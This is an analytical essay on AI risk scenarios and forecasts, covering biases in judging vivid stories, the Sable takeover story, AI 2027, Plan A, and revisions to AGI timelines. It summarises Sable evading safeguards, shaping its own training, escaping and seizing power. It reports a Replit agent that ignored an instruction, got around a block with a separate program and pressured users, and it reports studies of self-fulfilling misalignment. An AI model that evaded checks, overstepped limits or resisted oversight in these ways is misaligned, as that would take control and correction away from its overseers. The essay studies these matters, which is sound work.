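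The same abstract also reports that adding more detail to the tree, or to some of its branches, had only small effects. But a branch seemed more important when the researchers presented it as two branches. So filling in the details of a takeover might affect a reader less than presenting the takeover as two dangers, such as "the AI escapes and seizes power" and "the AI manipulates people into handing over power".

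Neglecting unlisted routes to an outcome can make someone too calm or too frightened. A reader who can't think of any way for an AI to kill eight billion people may conclude too quickly that there isn't one, while someone who has just read several stories of extinction may forget that humanity could also survive in ways the stories don't mention. Soares's list of things that have to go right could make readers too frightened if they don't ask what else could save us.

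Tversky and Kahneman describe a related bias. People who judge by scenarios favour an outcome reached by a series of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. For example, the success of a careful plan is easier to imagine than its failure. People could misjudge a plan for keeping superintelligence safe in the same way, because each step may look sensible and each way for it to fail may look far-fetched, even if the plan is more likely to fail than to succeed. This bias supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who think their opponents underestimate how many things could go wrong.

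### When more stories help

Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains how people can exaggerate a story and neglect the unlisted alternatives at the same time. On this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it that comes to mind. Writing s for support, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is

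P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

"AI kills everyone" covers many routes without naming them. If somebody unpacks it by naming the routes, more evidence comes to mind, and the total support usually goes up:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Here A₁ and A₂ are mutually exclusive routes that together make up A. A detailed description gives A₁ plenty of support. Everything else goes under a label such as "other", which brings little to mind.

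In another invented example, a reader has 2 units of support for extinction and 8 for survival, so she puts the chance of extinction at 20%. A writer then divides extinction into four routes, and the reader gives each one 1 unit of support. This raises the total for extinction to 4 and her estimate to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. If the writer describes ten routes, her estimate reaches 10 ÷ 18, or 56%, though the reader may have learned nothing about AI. If someone also unpacks survival, by describing how a ban might hold or how AIs might come to care about people, support for survival might rise from 8 to 20, and her estimate would fall back to 33%.

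Expertise doesn't prevent this. In 2001 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow reported experiments on experts' judgements of history, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Experts who unpacked the ways the crisis could have ended differently judged those alternatives more probable than experts who considered them together. The experts knew that the crisis had ended peacefully, so imagining alternatives may have usefully countered hindsight bias, which makes whatever happened look inevitable. But unpacking can also overcorrect. If someone gives four mutually exclusive alternatives a 30% chance each, the total is 120%, so at least one figure is too high.

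More stories therefore improve a reader's judgement if they describe possibilities she had neglected. If she had never considered that people could lose power gradually, without any AI attacking them, a good account of how that might happen would correct the omission. Five more versions of Sable's escape would mostly split one possibility into more specific cases. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that a hundred stories would convince more people than one, but many of those people would be convinced for a bad reason.

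A reader can protect herself by assigning probabilities to all the routes she has heard of, good and bad, and to everything else, so that they add up to 100%. Psychologists have also found that explaining one outcome affects people's judgement less if they then explain a different one. *AI 2027* has two endings, and humanity dies out in only one of them, which may help a little. But both endings continue the same story, so a reader who compares them still hasn't considered a future in which progress stalled years earlier.

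### Yudkowsky's warnings and Marcus's multiplication

Yudkowsky warned against judging the future by stories long before he helped to write one. His 2007 essay "Burdensome Details" discusses Tversky and Kahneman's experiments and advises readers to feel each added detail as a burden, because each needs its own evidence. Another essay from the same year, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence", criticises people who begin discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Film-makers choose events that make a good film, so the events aren't a sample of what tends to happen. Even viewers who don't believe the film can be misled if they take it as their starting point and adjust too little.

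By this standard the story of Sable is not evidence that AI will kill everyone, which is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that it isn't a prediction. But putting the story in the middle of a book that argues for extinction makes the error the essays describe more likely. A disclaimer may not prevent it, since Carroll's students knew they were only imagining things and their judgement was still affected.

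In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says *AI 2027* reminds him of the Linda problem, because people love vivid, concrete stories but are bad at estimating probabilities from them. He calls the scenario masterful storytelling but objects that it contains no serious analysis of alternatives. He also thinks it sometimes substitutes narrative for explanation. For example, readers learn about one of the later AIs from a briefing given to the President, so they never find out how it was built.

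Marcus then tries to calculate how likely the scenario is. He supposes that it depends on eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance, a figure he considers generous. The product is about one in 26 billion, and he concludes that he is much more likely to be hit by an asteroid.

The comparison with Linda is fair, but Marcus's calculation is a case of the multiple-stage fallacy, because each AI in the story helps to build the next. If each development had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the product would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. Marcus also says that if a development doesn't arrive on time, the rest of the timeline moves back. That would delay the scenario's catastrophe without preventing it. His product is at best an estimate of the chance that the whole story happens on schedule, which Kokotajlo himself considers extremely small.

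Marcus also objects that frightening stories speed up the race they are meant to slow. He thinks they help AI companies raise money by making superintelligence seem imminent, and that they encourage hawks in America and China. This could be true even if readers estimated every probability correctly, but he offers no measurements of the effect.

### Stories as training data

Language models learn from text that includes films, novels and forum posts about AIs that turn on their makers. Some researchers worry that a model in the role of an AI assistant will behave as AIs in its training text usually do, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports that AIs have deceived users and avoided shutdown in ways that closely resemble fiction. But the resemblance doesn't show that fiction caused the behaviour, and Alexander Turner,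 a Google DeepMind researcher who has written about the problem, says it is still "pretty hypothetical".

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) responds to readers of *AI 2027* who said the group shouldn't discuss such things at all. It mainly argues that what a model reads in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, matters less than post-training, when developers reward it for behaving in certain ways and solving difficult problems. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, seems to share the company's interest in animal rights, although most text on the internet was written by people who care less about them. The group expects post-training to become more important and the danger to come from there. It cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that ignored an instruction not to edit a file. When Replit blocked its access, the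 agent wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. OpenAI later found that cheating had become more common during the training of one of its models, which fits this argument well.

The group also discusses an experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on its tasks, and another on documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more. After the kind of further training that developers normally use to improve behaviour, it cheated much less, though a slight increase remained in one condition.

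Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, have since run a larger test. They trained four small language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on web text with most material about AI and sinister non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AIs in dangerous situations. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and summaries of film plots.

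Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude wrote the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In that scenario, an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor and plans to make it loyal to Agent-4. Claude turned this into a question about whether the model would do the same. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not to those in the other 1,503, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

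| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

So what a model reads about AI can affect its answers, but the result is reassuring for anyone who writes a single scenario. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text describing misaligned behaviour in pretraining alone. A 30,000-word scenario contains roughly 40,000 tokens, so they added the equivalent of about 125,000 scenarios. This made the model 6 percentage points worse on the matching questions and no worse on the others. These figures support AI Futures Project's earlier argument that anything it writes is "a drop in the ocean".

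The combined effect of all the writing about AI in the training data may matter more than the effect of any single story. Removing most discussion of AI from the data made the models noticeably better behaved, but this doesn't show that frightening stories caused the worse behaviour, because the filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion.

Post-training reduced the differences but didn't eliminate them. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs. This is evidence against AI Futures Project's view that pretraining matters much less, at least for small models, but it isn't decisive. The safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests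 for dangerous information, while the test questions were about deception and the pursuit of power.

The model trained on text about misaligned AIs did better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when the training data contains many examples of it. They also found that adding such documents in some other ways made the model worse after post-training. So nobody can yet say in general whether stories about hostile AI make a finished model more dangerous, less dangerous or neither.

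It is also unclear how well a model's answers to the questions predict what it would do. A model that has read thousands of documents in which AIs make the right choice may only have learned which answer people want. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that it learned more than particular answers, but a rule like "choose the nicer option" would be enough to explain this. Yudkowsky and Soares already doubt that a friendly chatbot wants what it appears to want, so these results would give them no reason to change their minds.

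A commenter on AI Futures Project's post suggests that post-training might control how a model behaves in familiar situations, while in unfamiliar ones the model falls back on characters it has read about. The commenter thinks that chatbots that encourage users' delusions may already be playing literary sycophants such as Iago. This would matter more for a superintelligence, because it would often be in situations that its developers hadn't trained it for. AI Futures Project's answer is that we have already failed if we ever switch on a superintelligence while hoping that odd details of its reading don't determine its behaviour.

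If stories affect AIs, developers can do more about it than writers. AI Futures Project suggests that developers could leave stories of misaligned AI out of the training data, or add a million stories in which AIs behave well. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than removing text about AI. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the examples only in the last tenth of the training before post-training, and the models' average score on tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. According to *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Aaron Silverbook has received $5,000 towards about five thousand novels in which AI turns out well. At 80,000 words each, the novels would contain about a tenth as much text as Tice and colleagues added in pretraining.

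## What writing a scenario is good for

If detailed stories distort people's estimates, writers need a reason to produce them other than improving those estimates. Writers have used scenarios to show that something could happen, find weak points in a plan, prepare for several possible futures and recommend a course of action. Each use requires different things of a story, so a scenario that works well for one may be useless for another.

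### Showing that a route exists

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, a company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours. Sable develops ways of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards don't detect, and decides to escape. It shapes its further training so that later versions share its aims, and copies of it gather money, computing power and human helpers outside the company. In Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Sable doesn't kill everyone at once, because it still needs people to keep the data centres running. It also puts off making itself much smarter, because it isn't sure that a smarter version would share its goals. Instead it starts a pandemic, and people give AI more and more of the economy to run as they struggle to find cures. Once Sable can manage without people, it becomes superintelligent, and everyone dies, either because it kills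 them or as a side effect of its factories.

The story is for people who can't see how a program in a data centre could kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares chose a near-future setting for convenience, and could have begun with a different breakthrough, a long stall or slow progress, but this matters little for that purpose. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that even if they could foresee the true path, it might not make the best scenario. They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would strain belief in a story, so they describe their own as "more plausible, and thus less realistic". A listener in 1925, who had probably never heard a radio, would have had to change her whole picture of the world before she could accept a description of social media, globalisation and obesity.

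They are probably right about this. But if a true account of the future would sound far-fetched, how convincing a reader finds Sable's story is weak evidence for or against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story of how everything goes. In their experience, the AI in optimistic stories is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is worth trying, because a sceptic who can't say what would stop an AI like Sable may find that she had no specific reason to expect that anything would. But failing wouldn't prove her wrong, because Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is easy to find implausible details in any story they could tell, and the same must be true of hers.

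Reviewers disagree about whether the story helped the book. Buck (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials of the book's title), calls the story "solid", although he doesn't accept the book's thesis. He thinks a real company would have increased the number of machines running Sable in steps. He also thinks Galvanic, which is supposed to be responsible, neglects precautions that he could take with a team of ten. Neither point troubles him much, because an incautious company would probably have met with disaster anyway, and readers can treat Galvanic as one.

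Alexander is more concerned with how the story would strike people who aren't already worried. He finds it "unnecessarily dramatic" and thinks each new twist gives readers another chance to decide that the story is crazy. He prefers scenarios in which everything sounds eerily normal, but he isn't neutral, because he helped write *AI 2027*. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005, who said that nobody would be foolish enough to let a dangerous AI use the internet or run a factory. Sable has to gain power through hacking and disease, whereas Alexander expects people to give AI that power willingly. Neither reviewer measured how the story affected ordinary readers, and Buck says he isn't good at predicting that.

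We can find out which details the story needs by changing them and checking whether the ending still follows. AI in Context, a video series from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also covered the book's main arguments. Its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists eight changes the series made to simplify the plot or to bring Sable closer to today's language models.

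| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | The video's Sable |
|---|---|
| Reasons mostly in strings of numbers | Reasons in tokens, as current models do |
| Thinks as one mind across 200,000 chips | Runs as many separate copies |
| Influences its future training through what it thinks while solving problems | Adjusts its own weights |

The list of changes doesn't include the ending. AI in Context concludes that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create a dangerous situation. The retelling is only weak evidence that this is possible, because people who set out to retell a story will adjust its other parts to reach the same ending.

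The video's page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, gives a better idea of which details matter. Under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?", it lists sources on seven subjects: AI that improves itself, a single run that brought huge progress, biological risk, resistance to shutdown, awareness of being tested, instrumental convergence and scheming. So the makers didn't need Sable's strange way of thinking, but they apparently still wanted evidence that an AI can make sudden progress.

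Collier attacks that assumption in *More Was Possible*. She says the story depends on AI passing quickly from below human level to far above it, and that the book introduces this idea in two sentences and never defends it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on it. She disagrees, because if AI improves gradually, people will have more than one chance to get alignment right. She also thinks these details matter in practice, since slightly different stories of takeover call for different research and laws.

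Another reader, with a background in social science and national security, noticed an unstated premise about what Sable wants. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that the book argues that an AI's desires are unpredictable, then tells a story in which the AI is determined to survive. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, but the reviewer also asks why Sable should regard its weights as itself, and why its copies should cooperate when identical twins often don't. An AI desperate to avoid retraining might also have to attack early, while still weak enough to lose. The story avoids this difficulty by making Sable strong enough from the start.

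A scenario meant to show that a route exists has to be possible, but it doesn't have to be probable. Buck's doubts about the pace of Galvanic's experiment therefore do little to weaken the scenario. But Yudkowsky and Soares would need a different one if there were a good argument that AI can't advance suddenly.

### Finding the gaps in a plan

Writers can also use scenarios to look for gaps in their own proposals. In October 2025, AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommended that anyone with a plan for advanced AI try to write a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better, and see where they get stuck. As they write, they keep asking "what happens next?" and "is the world in equilibrium?"

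Asking the first question helps identify plans that stop too early. Many people want America to beat China to artificial general intelligence. The post quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with its millions of AIs if it won by a year. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Anyone who recommends winning the race should know which of these they have in mind. Similarly, a government that plans to retrain office workers for manual jobs has to consider how soon AI researchers would build robots to do those jobs too.

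The world is in equilibrium if everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing and the limits they face. A plan often fails this test because somebody in it ignores an obvious temptation. In an invented treaty under which two countries stop developing AI, each country gains 10 points by complying, gains 30 by cheating undetected, and loses 20 if it is caught. If inspectors catch 30% of cheats, cheating is worth 15 points on average (0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20), so both countries will cheat. If inspectors catch 60%, cheating is worth 0 points on average, so both will comply. Complying is the better choice only if inspectors catch more than 40% of cheats, so anyone who writes a scenario in which both countries comply is implicitly assuming that inspectors can do this.

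The AI Futures Project found a gap of this kind in its own work. While writing the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which didn't exist, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. The group says the discovery also changed which policies it wants governments to pursue now. The writers had overlooked the problem despite thinking about AI policy for a long time, though an expert on arms control might have raised it without any story.

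The group concedes four costs:

- Readers get hung up on specifics. A story has to follow one path, so it can't easily show which events the author is confident about or which ones the conclusion depends on.
- A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy policymaker.
- An author who has filled in the details may feel more confident while still being confused about the parts she glossed over.
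- She may also plan too much around the one future she has described, even though her best guess may not be very likely. The group considers this perhaps the biggest risk.

We would expect the last two drawbacks from the experiments on vivid stories, and they affect the author as well as her readers. The group's remedies are outside reviewers, policies that would also work in other futures, and more scenarios with different starting points.

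Modest proposals also do badly on this test. A law that makes AI companies liable for harm would do little in the crisis of *AI 2027*, where one company must choose between using an AI it doesn't trust and losing its lead to a Chinese rival, but it might still prevent other harms. The group suggests that supporters of a small measure look for a scenario in which it makes a difference, then ask how much they had to change their usual picture of the future to find one. A commenter on the post doubts that equilibrium is a useful standard when leaders act on ego or whim. The group allows for actors who don't pursue their interests well, but wants the author to explain why.

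This use of scenarios doesn't require a probable story either. A treaty that nobody can verify is weak in almost any future, so it hardly matters which scenario exposed the problem. Other flaws appear only under special conditions, and the planner has to judge how likely those conditions are before putting much effort into fixing them. Failing the test is stronger evidence against a plan than passing is in its favor. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder who has no blueprint, but having one isn't enough reason to hire him.

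### Preparing for several futures

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND in the 1950s, helped bring the word "scenario" from film into planning. He described ways a nuclear war might begin, escalate and end, so that officials would think about decisions they preferred to avoid. An accidental war required different precautions from one that grew out of a political crisis, and a government could take both sets of precautions without deciding which war was more likely.

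Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell applied the method to business in the early 1970s. Oil had been cheap for years, and Shell's managers expected it to stay cheap. Wack's group described futures in which the producing countries restricted supply and the price jumped. The group also worked out what would have to happen for oil to stay cheap, and found that it would take three "miracles" at once. This was in effect the optimistic story that Yudkowsky and Soares ask their critics to write, and the group used it to show the managers how much they were assuming. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and within a few months the price had roughly quadrupled. By Wack's account, Shell adjusted faster than its rivals. Shell's success is famous, but we hear much less about companies whose scenarios turned out to be useless.

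Wack also separated what was uncertain from what had already been determined. After heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, floods are certain to reach the cities downstream within days. A planner can include an event like that in every scenario and vary only the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares treat extinction as already determined, while most of their critics think it is uncertain.

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), draws on interviews and reviews with more than 70 experts. It describes five futures, which it says "are not predictions", and scores each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on five major uncertainties.

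| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The writers left out new government policies so that officials could add their own and see what happened. GO-Science calls this stress-testing. For example, a law that applied only to the companies that build the most advanced models might work in the three scenarios where access is low. In the other two, where powerful systems are widely available, the law might also have to cover anyone who adapts or uses them. GO-Science also recommends backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to find a way to reach it.

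What officials learn from a set of scenarios depends on which futures it includes. GO-Science deliberately left out any largely favourable future, and none of its five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation. Officials therefore can't use the set to learn what they could achieve if governments worked closely together. The summaries also don't describe human extinction, although one scenario includes an AI system so general that nobody can test it for every use.

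Writing a scenario for every combination of uncertainties isn't practical. Five uncertainties with five possible values each give 3,125 combinations. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI risk, discusses a paper by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertainties and more than 15 million combinations. Kilian and colleagues reduced these to four scenarios by asking experts for forecasts and looking for clusters in the answers. But planners often use scenarios because they don't trust expert forecasts, and scenarios chosen this way may omit whatever the experts didn't expect.

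Planners can't avoid probabilities altogether. Convergence Analysis points out that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners have to decide which scenarios are more likely. Suppose policy A is worth 9 points in most futures but only 1 in a few dangerous ones, while policy B is worth 6 in all of them. A is better on average if the combined probability of the dangerous futures is below 37.5%, and B is better if it is higher. The planner only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below 37.5%, which doesn't require a precise forecast.

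For this purpose, a story has to be part of a varied set, and its probability matters only when policies conflict. Sable's story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book isn't enough by itself, and ten more stories about escaping AIs wouldn't help much, because they would all call for nearly the same preparations.

### Recommending a course

Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal between America and China. That is later than Kokotajlo expects, but it matches the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen.

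Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the deal with China would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also find existing chips, 98.5% of them by the authors' estimate, and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The authors calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a runaway improvement in AI, so the plan has to achieve its aims before then. In the mid-2030s the world pauses at AIs about as capable as the best human experts, and these AIs spend years working on alignment under heavy guard. Superintelligence follows in 2040 in the story, but Alexander says the authors would wait much longer if alignment remained unsolved.

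The authors also want any data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it collapses. By then the world would have perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, so a renewed race would be even faster than the one the deal had stopped. A planner is likely to think of such a provision only after asking what could happen after the deal is made.

The published responses from people close to the project are mostly favourable. Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, presents it as a minimum standard. He thinks anyone who proposes a different AI policy should be able to say where it leads and whether that is better than Plan A. Kevin Frazier, who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, praised the authors for inviting scrutiny and plans to assign the scenario to his law students.

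In the story, almost nothing important happens until America and China reach their deal. Kokotajlo now thinks serious American regulation should come first. He expects China to be more willing to sign once America has adopted a good version of the rules, though hawks say America can't act until China does. He also argues that slowing American research would slow China's, which he says largely depends on it.

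A harder problem is that the authors apply their equilibrium test to everyone except the American government. China and the other countries in the story try to cheat when it suits them, while America, Alexander says, is wise "by narrative fiat". That is reasonable in advice addressed to America, because an adviser may assume the advice will be taken. But America would have to keep taking it through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each had an 80% chance of producing a government that kept to the deal, the deal would have only a 64% chance of surviving both. The authors hope that trustworthy AI advisers will help voters and politicians choose well, but the deal would then depend on those advisers too.

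Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A's authors give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. If it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks the chance of total catastrophe would still be about 15%. The plan can be worth recommending despite these odds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% without the plan and 15% with it (the 50% is invented). Raising the chance of adoption from 5% to 20% would then reduce the overall risk from about 48% to 43%, even though the plan would probably still not happen.

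A prescriptive scenario therefore needs a possible course of action and a sound forecast of what would happen if people took it. Critics of Plan A can accept that governments might sign the deal but still dispute the forecast, by arguing that 1.5% of the world's chips would be enough for a dangerous secret project or that ten years would be too short to solve alignment. Kokotajlo himself isn't sure ten years would be enough, and thinks human researchers working without AI help would probably need longer.

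## How scenarios come to be read as forecasts

Few readers could mistake *AI 2040* for a prediction, since it shows governments doing what its authors don't expect them to do. *AI 2027*, which the same group published on 3 April 2025, is harder to classify because it is a forecast, but not the kind many people took it for.

### A best guess, month by month

"AI 2027" opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. A fictional American company called OpenBrain then builds a series of AIs that speed up its own research, and China steals one of them in February 2027. By the end of that year, AIs are better than people at everything. The story has two endings, a "race" in which humanity dies out and a "slowdown" in which it survives.

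AI 2027, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues, makes claims of different strengths in its introduction. It predicts without qualification that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It offers the scenario as a "best guess about what that might look like", and says that predicting this is impossible, like predicting the course of a third world war. But it also says that the scenario is not a recommendation and that the goal is "predictive accuracy". So Kokotajlo and his colleagues can't answer criticism of the story by saying that it was only an example, as Yudkowsky and Soares can.

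They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players acted out the events, and on comments from over 100 people. Supplements on the website present their research on topics such as the growth of computing power, and a computer model of when AI would automate programming. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

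Part of AI 2027's credibility came from Kokotajlo's successful earlier post, "What 2026 Looks Like", which went through the coming years one at a time. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, claims that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then admits some exceptions. Kokotajlo expected America to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that didn't come. He did foresee training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step before answering. He told Sun, in the jasmi.news interview, that dozens of people could have done as well but were busy building AI or trying to make it safe.

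Kokotajlo's post stops in 2026, although he had meant to continue until AI overtook people. He says he "chickened out" in an introduction that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum. So his success shows that he could foresee several years of progress made mostly by human researchers. It is weaker evidence that he can foresee what happens once AIs do the research, and most of *AI 2027* depends on that.

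### Where the year came from

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
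| January 2024, when drafting began | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's median when the group began its first draft. Two months before publication he moved his median to 2028, and 2027 remained only his mode, the single most likely year. The authors considered moving the story back by a year, but Kokotajlo says this would have taken a lot of time without really changing the story's implications. They put his later median in a footnote. Alexander was more open on his blog, where he subtitled *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a one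 in five chance that things would move at least that fast.

Since January 2026 the authors' dates have moved earlier again. The later updates mostly concern earlier milestones, whose dates don't belong in the same table. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August the AI Futures Project added company revenue and productivity gains to its methods, which changed the dates little. At that time Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough for a company to do without its human researchers, would arrive before 2029.

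The forecast dates shifted sharply on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast that the superhuman researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that AGI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence is a report by METR, which sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI. But according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so hardly anyone outside the company can judge how convincing it is.

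This forecast can be misread in the same way as the first. Its title ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a rapid cycle in which AIs build better AIs. The text says this is "likely" if nobody deliberately slows things down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that people are treating full superintelligence in that year as the baseline rather than a possibility.

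### An old mode and a new median

The group published a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025, and in January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for the possible end of humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which closely resembles a Guardian story, reports that he and his colleagues expect AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gives 2034 as their new date for superintelligence.

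The AI Futures Project found three errors in this coverage. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Several compared the old mode with a new median, or with the date the new model produces when every setting is at its median. And several attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, when they came from Lifland's settings.

Together, these errors make the change in Kokotajlo's forecast look larger than it was. Someone who read that he had replaced 2027 with 2034 would think his forecast had moved by seven years, but his median for AGI had moved by about two and a half, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Lifland's had moved by about three and a half years, from 2031 to the start of 2035.

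The date a model gives when each input is set to its median is a different statistic from both the mode and the median of the date itself. Suppose a milestone requires two independent inventions, and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. With both arrival dates set to their medians, the model gives 2030. But the chance that both inventions have arrived by then is 25%, so the median date for the milestone is later than 2030.

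*Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad*, an article on the small Argentine site Ekko Noticias, goes further and says that Kokotajlo predicted the end of the world for April 2027. The scenario has two endings, and humanity dies in only one of them, in 2030.

Kokotajlo had told Sun on jasmi.news that readers sometimes took the authors to be more confident than they were, though he thought most people didn't make that mistake. By January the AI Futures Project was less sure of that. It maintains that it stated its uncertainty several times in *AI 2027* and labelled the settings on its website. But it concedes that comparing the right statistics was "tricky", because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It also concedes that people other than journalists were confused. In November 2025 it had added a note to the scenario saying that 2027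 was only the most likely year, and it now also made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

These corrections are reasonable, but they came late. A newspaper that wants one number will take it from the title, and the number in this title was a mode, the single most likely value.

### Objections to the model and the title

The most detailed criticism came from titotal, a computational physicist who examined the code behind the timelines. Part of his objection was that people might have taken the project seriously because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research, which he found much weaker than it looked.

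His main example concerns the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI can complete reliably. Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the horizon doubles again and again and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

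4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, wherever it starts. An AI that began with a horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes would need about 36 more doublings, and the curve would fit them all into the same 45 months. A curve like this can still be a fair approximation for a short period, and the authors switched to another method once the horizon was long enough. But a forecast that depends so little on what AIs can do today needs a strong argument for the shape of the curve, and titotal found the authors' arguments thin. He also complained that they had treated the 10% as certain.

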